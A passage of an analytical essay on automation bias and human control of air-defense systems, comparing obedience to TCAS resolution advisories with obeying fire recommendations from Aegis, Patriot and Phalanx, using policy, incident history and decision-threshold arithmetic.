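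Pilots made the same mistake in an experiment on icing by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues summarise. A continuously updated graph of the aid's confidence made the pilots less prone to automation bias than a single figure for its overall reliability. But many of them always rejected low-confidence advice, even when it was correct. If there are two possible actions and low-confidence advice is right 65 percent of the time, a pilot who always does the opposite will be wrong 65 percent of the time. Such a rule is tempting under time pressure because weighing a probability against what the instruments show takes longer than obeying or refusing.

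Other work has also found no benefit from finer figures. In an experiment where people judged whether there were more blue or orange dots, neither a percentage nor odds such as 39 to 1 improved their use of the aid. The evidence for adding a confidence figure to an order that someone must follow within seconds is therefore weak. The evidence for adding reasons is better, but it comes from people choosing between vehicles, which was a slower and more complicated decision than whether to climb or descend.

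### Students, cadets and trained crews

Few of these participants resemble the people who would use such a system at work. The pilots in the icing experiments come closest, but only nine used each display, so a few unusual pilots could have changed the result. The cadets will become officers, but they were students answering a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit. The students in the vehicle experiment averaged about 20 years old.

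Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a study of mammogram reading in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system's recommendation. It also cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone than inexperienced ones to errors of omission. The two findings are compatible, because an expert may be better at recognising a wrong recommendation but also more used to relying on the system to alert them to problems. The West Point study could not test this, because its participants never had to act without being prompted.

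Asking professionals whether they would trust a machine does not establish whether they would follow its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants advised by a robot often wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none described following it blindly. Their written reasons may not match what they do when they are unsure and the robot's advice conflicts with their own judgment. The two studies also asked different questions, since someone can distrust a computer's moral judgment but trust its visual recognition.

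The aids in these experiments were also wrong far more often than a system in service should be. Advice was wrong in 25 percent of cases in the vehicle task, 30 percent in the icing task and about half in the aircraft survey. Researchers need frequent errors to get enough data, but frequent errors can keep participants alert. A crew whose system has been right for years may check it much less. But participants in a laboratory don't risk killing anyone, so they may have checked less carefully than a crew would.

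Experience with TCAS suggests the opposite, since many airline pilots respond to RAs too slowly or too weakly. Laboratory participants only had to press a button to follow advice, whereas a pilot has to fly a manoeuvre. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which source people believe than about how well they carry out an order.

Crews also work under procedures, which the cadets, students and civilians did not. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military tells its personnel, through its procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the results could be bad even if no individual is biased. As an example, Horowitz and Kahn attribute the Patriot air-defense system's fatal accidents in 2003 partly to errors in its automated identification of targets and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings.

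## How air-defense systems divide the decision to fire

An air-defense system can show the tracks and let the operator decide, recommend an engagement and wait for approval, or fire by itself unless the operator stops it, as Patriot does in its automatic settings. Many systems can work in all three ways, and commanders choose the setting to suit the threat.

| Arrangement | What the operator sees | What the operator has to do | If the operator does nothing |
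|---|---|---|---|
| Track data only | Position, height, speed and identity of each track | Decide whether it is a threat and order the shot | No shot |
| Recommended engagement | The same, with a target proposed for engagement | Approve or refuse | No shot |
| Automatic engagement mode | The same, with notice of the coming shot | Stop the shot if it is wrong | The system fires |

An air-defense display that shows only track data is a status display, like a traffic advisory, while one that recommends an engagement is a command display, like a resolution advisory (RA). The closest airliner equivalent to an automatic engagement mode is the Airbus autopilot that flies an RA unless the pilot disconnects it.

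Even a plain track display contains some conclusions. A "hostile" or "unknown" symbol may come from the computer, from another ship or from a colleague at the next console, and the operator often can't tell how good the evidence behind it is. Much of that evidence comes from Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly military aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because civilian aircraft don't carry the military codes and equipment breaks down.

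### Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx

Aegis is the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers and some allied warships. It combines the ship's radar with data from other ships and aircraft, and it controls the ship's missiles. In the combat information center, the crew watches a map where the shape of each symbol marks a contact as friend, enemy or unknown. An operator can select a symbol to read the contact's height, speed and IFF replies.

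The crew can also give Aegis rules in advance, called doctrine statements, for how to treat a track with a given speed, height or heading. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of the first American policy on autonomous weapons, describes Aegis's settings in *Army of None* (2018). In manual operation, people direct each engagement. In the semi-automatic settings, Aegis prepares the engagement, but a person must take the last step. In the Auto-Special setting, Aegis fires at any track that fits the rules, and the crew can only break off the engagement. A separate switch blocks firing altogether.

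Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Its two operators sit at consoles that show track symbols and a list of targets in order of urgency. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to press a button to engage a target. In automatic mode, Patriot launches at the calculated time unless an operator has intervened. Automatic mode exists mainly for ballistic missiles, because crews may have only seconds to consider one, compared with minutes for an aircraft.

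John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot for the US Army over several decades, argued that supervising the automatic mode is harder than it looks. Operators spend long periods with nothing to do and must then spot an error within seconds. They need to understand the system at least as well as people who fire it by hand, but they get less practice.

Phalanx is a 20 mm gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defenses. It has its own radars and can search, track, fire and check whether it has hit the target without outside help. In manual mode, it does everything up to the shot and then waits for a person to press the button. In automatic mode, it fires at targets whose speed and course meet its criteria, and the operator can hold fire. Phalanx doesn't use IFF, so a person has to make sure that no friendly aircraft is flying toward the ship before switching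 the gun to automatic.

That precaution protects only against dangers that people anticipate. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud. A few rounds hit the Missouri but killed nobody.

### How many seconds are left

A missile that first appears on radar at 25 kilometres and flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, leaves defenders about 83 seconds before impact. At 1,000 metres per second, it leaves them 25 seconds.

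For a sea-skimming missile, 25 kilometres is a realistic detection distance, because the curve of the Earth hides the missile beyond that range. Radar can detect a target out to about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in metres. An antenna 16 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 4 metres from 24.7 kilometres away. A more powerful radar on the same mast would not detect it any sooner, but a radar on an aircraft overhead could.

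The operator doesn't get all of this time. The system needs a few seconds to establish a track, and the interceptor needs time to reach the target before the target is too close. The time left for a decision is

decision time = (R − K)/v − K/u − p

where R is the distance at first detection, K is the distance at which the interceptor must hit, v is the missile's speed, u is the interceptor's average speed and p is the processing time. Suppose that the interceptor averages 800 metres per second and that processing takes 5 seconds. These two figures and the interception distances below are invented, but of a plausible size.

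| Measure | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at 25 km to impact | 83 s | 25 s |
| Time to decide, interception at 5 km | 55 s | 9 s |
| Time to decide, interception at 10 km | 33 s | None |
| Time inside a gun range of 1.5 km | 5 s | 1.5 s |

A crew would want to intercept at 10 kilometres to leave room for a second shot if the first misses. Even an instant decision would come 2.5 seconds too late to intercept the faster missile at that distance. A person has time to approve the shot at the slower missile, with about as long as a pilot has to respond to an RA, or more.

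An operator who has to approve each engagement has less time per missile when several arrive at once. If four slow missiles appear together, the 55 seconds available becomes about 14 seconds per missile. Four fast ones would leave just over 2 seconds each. Military planners call an attack with more weapons than the defense can handle a saturation attack, and it can overwhelm the operators before the launchers reach their limit.

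The crew of a gun like Phalanx has too little time to usefully examine a target after it comes within range. US officials said that in January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away in the Red Sea. At 300 metres per second, the missile would have reached the ship in about 5 seconds. The crew can decide beforehand whether to put the gun in automatic mode, and can hold fire if they already know that a target is friendly.

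### What American policy allows

The governing American text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without fixing what level is appropriate. It also sorts weapons by what happens after someone has switched them on:

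- A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous system can do the same, but the operator can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

Automatic engagement mode belongs in the last group. A system that recommends an engagement and waits for approval is semi-autonomous, even if the computer found, identified and ranked the target and chose the moment to fire. The definition depends on who makes the final selection, so the system is semi-autonomous whether the operator checks each recommendation or approves every one within two seconds. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse these categories.

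Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into use. Supervised air defense is an exception. A system needs no such review if an operator supervises it and it engages materiel targets (objects, not people) in local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks". It must be defending either a staffed installation or a crewed platform, such as a ship. A similar exception covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

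The exception removes only the senior review. The Department of Defense still requires realistic testing, a legal review and trained operators. The controls must make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The policy does not specify how little time makes an attack time-critical, in seconds, or set a minimum time for an operator to intervene. If a gun completes an engagement in 5 seconds, an operator's power to stop it offers little protection. The policy also leaves unclear how the exception applies to crewed aircraft. An aircraft is materiel, but destroying it would kill the people aboard, and aircraft occupants are the usual victims when air defenses fire at the wrong target.

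The directive allows a supervised system to select and engage targets with no further human input, so a person doesn't have to approve each engagement. Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than this. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official maintains that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the directive, which usually means that a person approves each engagement.

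The policy is also under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. No updated text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 version remains the best statement of the policy.

In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch warned in March that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. The directive itself probably still contained the requirement, since Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, treated it as part of the directive that summer. But Liang also reads the January memo as a sign that the Pentagon would reconsider earlier restraints, so the concern about the coming revision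 is reasonable.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the existing review process into law. It would require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to record how they selected targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, somewhat like the incident data that aviation authorities collect on RAs. Liang called the bill's path through Congress uncertain, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

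*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of a weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and directs other weapons. People tend to apply the directive to the munition itself. The institute's argument fits air defense well because the decisions that matter in Aegis and Patriot happen in the control system.

### Other governments

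Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Britain's defense ministry also refers to meaningful human control through involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles for military AI call for appropriate judgement and care, and for clear human responsibility. A Phalanx in automatic mode could meet all of these requirements, since a government can maintain that switching the gun on and watching it is appropriate involvement when there are 5 seconds to act.

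According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 130 countries support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and about a dozen oppose it, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A gun that fires only at missiles might be allowed under such a ban, but an automatic mode that could engage crewed aircraft would be harder to justify.

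States met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiations. They agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus A300 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship, which carried the Aegis combat system, was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used, and was climbing along a civil air route toward Dubai.

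Aegis tracked the airliner correctly. The ship's data tapes show that it climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it and gave civilian transponder replies throughout. But an operator reported a reply associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The US Navy's investigators, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left his IFF equipment pointed there after the airliner moved on. Others in the room then reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up toward the ship.

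The display made it harder to catch that mistake. The large screens showed the aircraft's position and course but not its altitude, which appeared as a number on a small separate readout. To see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, someone had to read the number, remember it and compare it with a later one. The investigators recommended putting altitude on the large screens.

The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The crew sent several radio warnings, which the airliner didn't answer. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had watched the same aircraft and judged it was no threat, though he wasn't in a gun battle.

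The investigators concluded that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had probably led the crew to distort what they were reading. The captain relied on his crew's reports, which contradicted the Aegis data. The investigators did not attribute the decision to any recommendation from Aegis.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 shortly after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air-defense crews were expecting retaliation. Iran had not closed its airspace to civil flights.

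According to Iran's accident investigators, the crew of a short-range Tor missile unit had moved their vehicle and failed to realign it with north, so every direction on the display was wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was southeast of the unit and heading northwest, but the operator saw a target to the west-southwest heading northeast.

The operator tried to report the target to his command center, but the message did not get through. The procedures required him to wait for permission, but he fired without it within about a minute of detecting the aircraft. He fired a second missile about half a minute later.

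The Iranian account presents this as the operator's own decision and mentions no machine recommendation. Canada, which had lost 55 citizens, set up a forensic team that reviewed the case in 2021 without full access to Iran's evidence. The team accepted that a misaligned radar was plausible but did not think it excused the error. A wrong bearing would not have changed the target's height or climb, and a properly trained operator should have considered both.

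A rule requiring human permission to fire did not protect the airliner. Such a rule works only if the operator holds fire when nobody answers the request, and this operator believed a missile might be about to strike.

### USS Gettysburg and the two Super Hornets

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew of two had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, whose pilot had lit his afterburners to outrun it. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

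The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) recounts that the jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" contacts and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Houthi forces had been firing such missiles and drones at the ships that night, sooner than the Americans expected. The crew also believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

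Several sources of information that should have corrected them were working badly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the Navy's investigation:

- The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly, sometimes showing old data.
- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been dropping out for days.
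- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement.
- A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

The watch had also changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025).

That ignorance made the label "unknown" harder to interpret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of the approaching tracks are friendly and that an enemy never gives a friendly reply. If IFF misses 1 friendly aircraft in 100, a track that doesn't reply has about a 1 percent chance of being friendly. If it misses half of them, the chance is 33 percent. The screen shows the same symbol in both cases, so only someone who knows the state of the equipment can tell them apart.

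People had chances to stop the engagement. A call of "Stop shooting at us" came over a voice circuit, but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Both missiles had been fired within about a minute. To help the second jet, people who did not yet understand what was happening would have had to order a cease-fire almost immediately.

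The investigators blamed the captain's decision, which they judged wrong given all the information he had, and found that others at several levels could have prevented it. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It omits the equipment faults, which seem too important to leave out. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, but better teamwork could not have repaired the IFF. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the underlying IFF problem also affected other types of ship, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

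The accounts of the investigation describe the captain deciding to engage and mention no recommendation from Aegis. They also do not state which mode Aegis was in, so it may have ranked the jets as threats or proposed the shots. The established facts are that the display showed the crew an uncertain identity and that people judged it to be hostile.

In 2003, the Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Patriot crews trusted these classifications, and their units shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen.

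## From collision avoidance to air defense: the argument premise by premise

The Patriot crews of 2003 did much what aviation rules ask of a pilot: they trusted the computer and acted. Pilots who treat an RA this way are right to do so, for reasons that fit into six premises:

1. There is no time to consult anyone.
2. The pilot has no better information than TCAS.
3. Obeying a false RA costs little.
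4. The other crew wants the same outcome, and the two TCAS units coordinate.
5. Engineers tested the logic on large sets of realistic encounters.
6. Everyone knows the rule in advance, and narrow exceptions remain.

The list reconstructs the argument from reasons that the BFU, EUROCONTROL and ICAO gave in different documents. The premises also support one another. For example, because a false RA does so little harm, TCAS is useful even though many of its RAs are unnecessary.

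Other writers have extended parts of this argument beyond airliners. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), about a test version of the F-16 fighter, places TCAS among the forerunners of software that keeps a pilot or an AI within safe manoeuvres. CASTAC's *Why Should I Obey a Machine?* (2013), by a social scientist on a NASA project, uses Überlingen to argue that training people to respond automatically won't settle every conflict of authority. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) looks to civilian safety standards, including those for autopilots, for lessons about weapons. None of the three applies the precedence rule to an order to fire, so most of the tests below are inferences.

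In each of the following three cases, which use invented numbers, the computer recommends firing. In the first, a missile flies at 300 metres per second toward a warship with 300 people on board, far from any civil traffic. In the second, an unidentified aircraft near a civil air route approaches a similar ship, and it may be an airliner carrying 200 people. In the third, 40 small drones head for an air base beside a city.

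| Premise | Missile at sea | Aircraft near an air route | Drones beside a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No time to consult | Holds for fast missiles | Fails | Holds for each drone, fails for the raid |
| 2. No better information | Holds for motion, less for identity | Fails | Holds for motion, fails for what lies below |
| 3. A false order costs little | Usually holds | Fails | Depends on where the shot falls |
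| 4. Shared aim and coordination | Fails | Shared aim, little coordination | Holds only among the defenders |
| 5. Realistic tests | Partly holds | Holds for airliners, not for disguised attackers | Weak |
| 6. Known rule, narrow exceptions | Possible within the crew | Fails | Possible within the base |

### Seconds for a missile, minutes for an aircraft

If the crew want to hit the missile while it is still 5 kilometres away, they have about 55 seconds to decide whether to fire. If it flew at 1,000 metres per second, they would have 9 seconds. The longer time, unlike the shorter one, lets a captain ask one useful question, such as whether any friendly aircraft are still in the air.

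The crew have much longer to respond to the aircraft. Suppose the radar detects it 80 kilometres away, flying at 220 metres per second, and the crew want to intercept it no closer than 15 kilometres. With the same interceptor and processing time as in the missile example, they have about four and a half minutes. But an attacker could release a missile from 40 kilometres. Stopping it before then leaves about two minutes, which is still enough to call the aircraft on the emergency frequency and ask a civil controller about it. If the crew wait too long and the aircraft releases a missile, they must defend against it as in the first case, which is dangerous but not hopeless.

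Drones flying at 50 metres per second take 200 seconds to cover 10 kilometres. With 40 of them, an operator who approves every shot has 5 seconds for each. This time pressure doesn't by itself justify obeying each recommendation, because the operator can decide once that this is an attack and which directions of fire are off limits, then let the computer choose targets within those limits. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, most participants in the debate find autonomy more acceptable when a weapon defends a fixed base or a ship.

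*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics, gives a physical reason to doubt that a person can use the time well. Even an attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act, and the slower missile flies 150 metres in that time. This delay matters when a gun has a five-second window, but hardly at all when an aircraft is minutes away.

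The other, more serious reason is that people under time pressure tend not to weigh all the relevant information, so extra minutes may not improve the decision. The captain of the Vincennes had more than three minutes and still shot down an airliner. But his crew had a poor altitude display, so their failure is a reason to improve the displays and only a weak reason to make operators obey a recommendation.

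### What radar does not measure

TCAS requires data on the other aircraft's motion but not on who is on board, since a collision is equally bad whoever they are. A weapon requires both, and the second premise is much weaker for identity than for motion.

The radar measures the speed and course of the missile at sea better than the crew can by eye from the deck. But the crew may know that their own jets are due back, and that information may not be in the computer. Near an air route, people have more information of this kind, such as a flight schedule, a telephone call from a civil controller, or a warning from the previous watch that the IFF equipment has been failing. At the base, a person may know which streets people are sheltering in.

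This information may not reach the person who fires. In 1994, American F-15 pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. According to Technology and Society, one controller on a radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the area, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

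A computer with only the F-15s' data would not have known about the permission either. Someone who favours obedience could say that the case shows how human knowledge performs in practice, but a rule of obedience makes sense only after the computer has the information.

Ladkin's (2002) objection to compulsory RAs concerns a crew who hear of an aircraft that their display doesn't show. The objection is more troubling in air defense than in aviation. *Technical Note RVS-Occ-02-02* concludes that no uniform advice can cover this crew. TCAS helps them most by giving the rough position of the aircraft it does show, and TCAS I, which has only a status display, would do this just as well.

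Air-defense operators regularly hear about aircraft, friendly and hostile, that are missing from their own screens or mislabeled, which rarely happens to pilots. Some of these reports are wrong, as the controller's was over Überlingen, and operators would be right to ignore those. But a duty to obey the computer would require them to ignore the correct reports too.

An enemy can also deceive the sensors on purpose. A drone can fly along an air route and broadcast a civilian code. A cheap decoy can imitate a missile and draw an expensive interceptor. An enemy might even try to make a defender shoot down an airliner. Image recognition can be fooled too, and the ICRC describes researchers who got a program to classify a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Someone who fools a battery that always obeys its computer can choose what it shoots at, whereas a forged TCAS signal can usually move an aircraft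 by only a few hundred feet.

Distrusting the computer doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) cites a simulator study in which crews who believed TCAS was malfunctioning were likely to restrict it to TAs or put it on standby. An enemy who uses decoys to make a battery's crew switch off its automatic mode may gain more than one who only makes them waste a few interceptors. A better defense is to let the computer recommend a shot only when different kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared, agree. The ICRC also suggests that a person check the classification against live video, but warns that altered images can fool people too.

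### How sure is sure enough

A false RA moves an aircraft a few hundred feet. A ship that fires at a missile that isn't there loses an interceptor it may need a minute later, and one that fires at an airliner kills everyone on board. The third premise therefore clearly fails in the airliner case, but refusing to fire can also kill people, and the two risks have to be weighed.

Let p be the chance that the command is right. C is the cost of obeying a false command, and L is the loss that obeying a true one prevents. Someone who always obeys loses C whenever the command is false, an average of (1 − p) × C. Someone who always refuses loses p × L. Obeying is better if

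p > C / (C + L)

Only the ratio of C to L matters. Doctors use a similar threshold to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease.

| Command | C | L | Obey if the chance that it is right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA | 1 | 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Fire at a missile in empty waters | 1 | 300 | 0.003 |
| Fire at a possible airliner | 200 | 300 | 0.4 |
| Fire at a drone over open ground | 0.1 | 5 | 0.02 |
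| Fire at a drone over the city | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

Except for the RA, the numbers represent lives, and a wasted interceptor counts as a small risk to life later. In the last row, a drone would kill 5 people if it reached the base, but debris from shooting it down would kill 4 people in the city. A correct shot therefore saves a net of only one life, and the threshold rises from 2 to 80 percent because the same drone is over the city.

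An RA is worth following even if there is only one chance in 10,000 that it is preventing a collision, so pilots don't need to judge how reliable a particular RA is. The threshold for shooting at the possible airliner is 4,000 times as high, assuming that the attack would kill everyone on the ship and that shooting would certainly prevent it. If an attack would kill 40 of the crew on average, the threshold rises to 200 / 240, or 83 percent.

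Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 is an extreme case of the same logic. Soviet satellites indicated that American missiles were coming, and Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, he put the odds at 50/50. He reported a false alarm, and he was right. Believing a false warning could have started a nuclear war, while believing a true one would mainly have allowed the Soviet Union to retaliate. C was enormous compared with L, so a 50% chance that the warning was real was far too low to justify reporting an attack.

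The formula allows only two choices, but the crew facing the aircraft have time for a third. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors two thresholds instead of one. They should withhold treatment below the first, treat above the second, and test in between. A radio challenge could serve as the test. Suppose the crew fire only if the aircraft doesn't answer. Suppose also that one airliner in ten fails to answer, and that one attacker in ten gets through, either because it gives a false answer or because the crew lose their chance to fire while waiting.

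The average loss from asking is then 20 × (1 − p) + 30 × p. This is smaller than the loss from holding fire if p is above 7 percent, and smaller than the loss from firing at once if p is below 86 percent. Asking is therefore better than either for most values of p. A pilot with an RA cannot ask, because the time would run out before the answer came.

### When attackers are rare

The chance that a command is right depends on how many of the aircraft in view are attackers, as well as on the quality of the computer. Suppose that a system recognises 99 percent of attackers and wrongly labels 1 percent of all other aircraft as hostile. These are its results for 10,000 aircraft:

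| Share of attackers | Attackers labelled hostile | Others labelled hostile | Chance that a hostile label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 990 | 90 | 92% |

The computer is equally accurate in every row. With the 40 percent threshold for a possible airliner, its recommendation is worth following only if at least 1 aircraft in 150 is an attacker. A rule that suits a battery near the front could therefore be disastrous beside an air route in a quiet week, even though the operator's screen would look the same in both places.

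False RAs are also common, but they don't undermine the precedence rule, because even a command that is right 1 percent of the time is at a hundred times the threshold for an RA.

Whether the computer or the crew should decide also depends on how common attackers are. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* compares the two by their rates of misses and false alarms, the harm from each error, and the prior chance that something is wrong. Suppose the computer misses 5 percent of attackers and mislabels 1 percent of other aircraft, while a cautious crew misses 20 percent and mislabels 0.2 percent. If the harm from a miss is 300 and from a false alarm 200, the crew does better when fewer than about 1 aircraft in 29 is an attacker, and the computer does better when attackers are more common. The same navy could reasonably give precedence to the crew in peacetime and to the computer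 during an attack.

An average over many shots can also mislead. Breaking Defense reports that two of 11 Patriot launches in 2003 shot down allied aircraft. If the other nine were correct, a recommendation to fire was right 82 percent of the time, well above most thresholds in the table. But an operator who could have separated the two doubtful tracks from the nine clear ones would have had a different figure for each group. An operator needs the probability that the recommendation is right for targets like the one on the screen, and 11 launches are too few to estimate it well.

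### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula counts a sailor and a passenger equally, although the sailor, unlike the passenger, accepted some danger by joining the navy. It leaves out the possibility that shooting down the wrong aircraft could start a war. It also takes p as given, although the law sets many requirements for how the operator arrives at it.

Under the law of armed conflict, attackers must do everything feasible to attack only lawful targets, to minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack when circumstances change. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), an article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, applies these duties to autonomous weapons. A crew that is 45 percent sure of an incoming attack and has two minutes left therefore can't fire just because its confidence exceeds a 40 percent threshold. It must use the remaining time to do what it can to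 check that the target is lawful and to minimise civilian harm.

The article also accepts that relying on an autonomous weapon may satisfy these duties in some circumstances, but that people may need to be directly involved in others. This division fits the cases fairly well, because a person has little to verify about a missile over empty waters and much more to verify about an aircraft near an air route.

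Responsibility is harder to transfer in air defense than in aviation, where a reported RA temporarily relieves the controller of it. Work (2021) points out in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that countries discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention agreed in 2019 that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use force. *Automating the Right Stuff* quotes a rule requiring anyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law. An operator who obeys a recommendation may have a good excuse, but responsibility must stay with the operator, the commander who ordered obedience, or both, rather than pass to the computer.

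Some critics would go further and reject a machine's order to kill because it comes from a machine. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges such arguments, including the claim that machines can never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. The case against obedience near an air route depends instead on the harm a false order can cause, what the operator may know, and who must answer for the result.

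### An opponent who wants the collision

Two airline crews both want to avoid a collision. In air defense, the incoming missile is designed to hit the ship and may weave to avoid the interceptor, so no data exchange can give the two sides compatible instructions.

TCAS provides most of its benefit even when the other aircraft does nothing to help. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, leaving about 12.5 percent of the original risk, and by a factor of about 62 when both had it and both crews responded, leaving about 1.6 percent. But an aircraft without TCAS is still not trying to cause a collision, so the factor of 8 is weak evidence of how well such a system would work against an attacker.

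Neither an airliner's crew nor the crew of a defending ship wants the airliner shot down, but the two lack coordination. The airliner's transponder and radio may identify it to the ship, but the ship's crew cannot reliably tell whether the pilots have heard their warnings, and the pilots cannot know what the ship's computer is about to recommend.

The fourth premise does have a good counterpart on the defender's side. Suppose the base has enough launchers to fire 40 interceptors at the 40 drones at once. If each crew picks a target at random, without knowing what the others have chosen, on average only 25 or 26 drones have an interceptor aimed at them. The other 14 or 15 get through while several crews shoot at the same target. A computer that assigns one drone to each interceptor avoids this, just as coordination keeps two aircraft from both climbing.

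Each crew should then follow its assignment even if another drone looks like a better target, because it can't see what the other crews are doing. This is probably the closest air defense comes to the logic of the precedence rule. But the computer's advantage is in assigning drones to crews, and the decision that the drones are hostile and that anyone should shoot must come from another source.

### What testing can show

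EUROCONTROL's simulations drew on millions of hours of real traffic, yet *Game theoretic modeling* describes the main problem with TCAS as a mismatch between how its designers assumed pilots would behave and how pilots actually behave. If such a mismatch can arise with trained crews who want to cooperate, it is likely to be worse with enemies who study the defense and change their tactics.

A statistical rule of thumb indicates how much testing is needed. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is below 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. A system that completed thirty trials against live missiles without an error could therefore still have an error rate of up to about 10 percent.

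The prospects are much better for airliners. If 1 aircraft in 10,000 is an attacker, a hostile label reaches the 40 percent threshold only if the computer mislabels fewer than about 1 innocent aircraft in 6,700. A tester could check this by feeding the computer the recorded tracks of about 20,000 civil flights, which busy airspace produces within days, and confirming that it labels none of them hostile. A navy can therefore test for false alarms almost as thoroughly as EUROCONTROL tested TCAS, but it can't test for missed attacks this way because there is no comparable record of attackers disguised as airliners.

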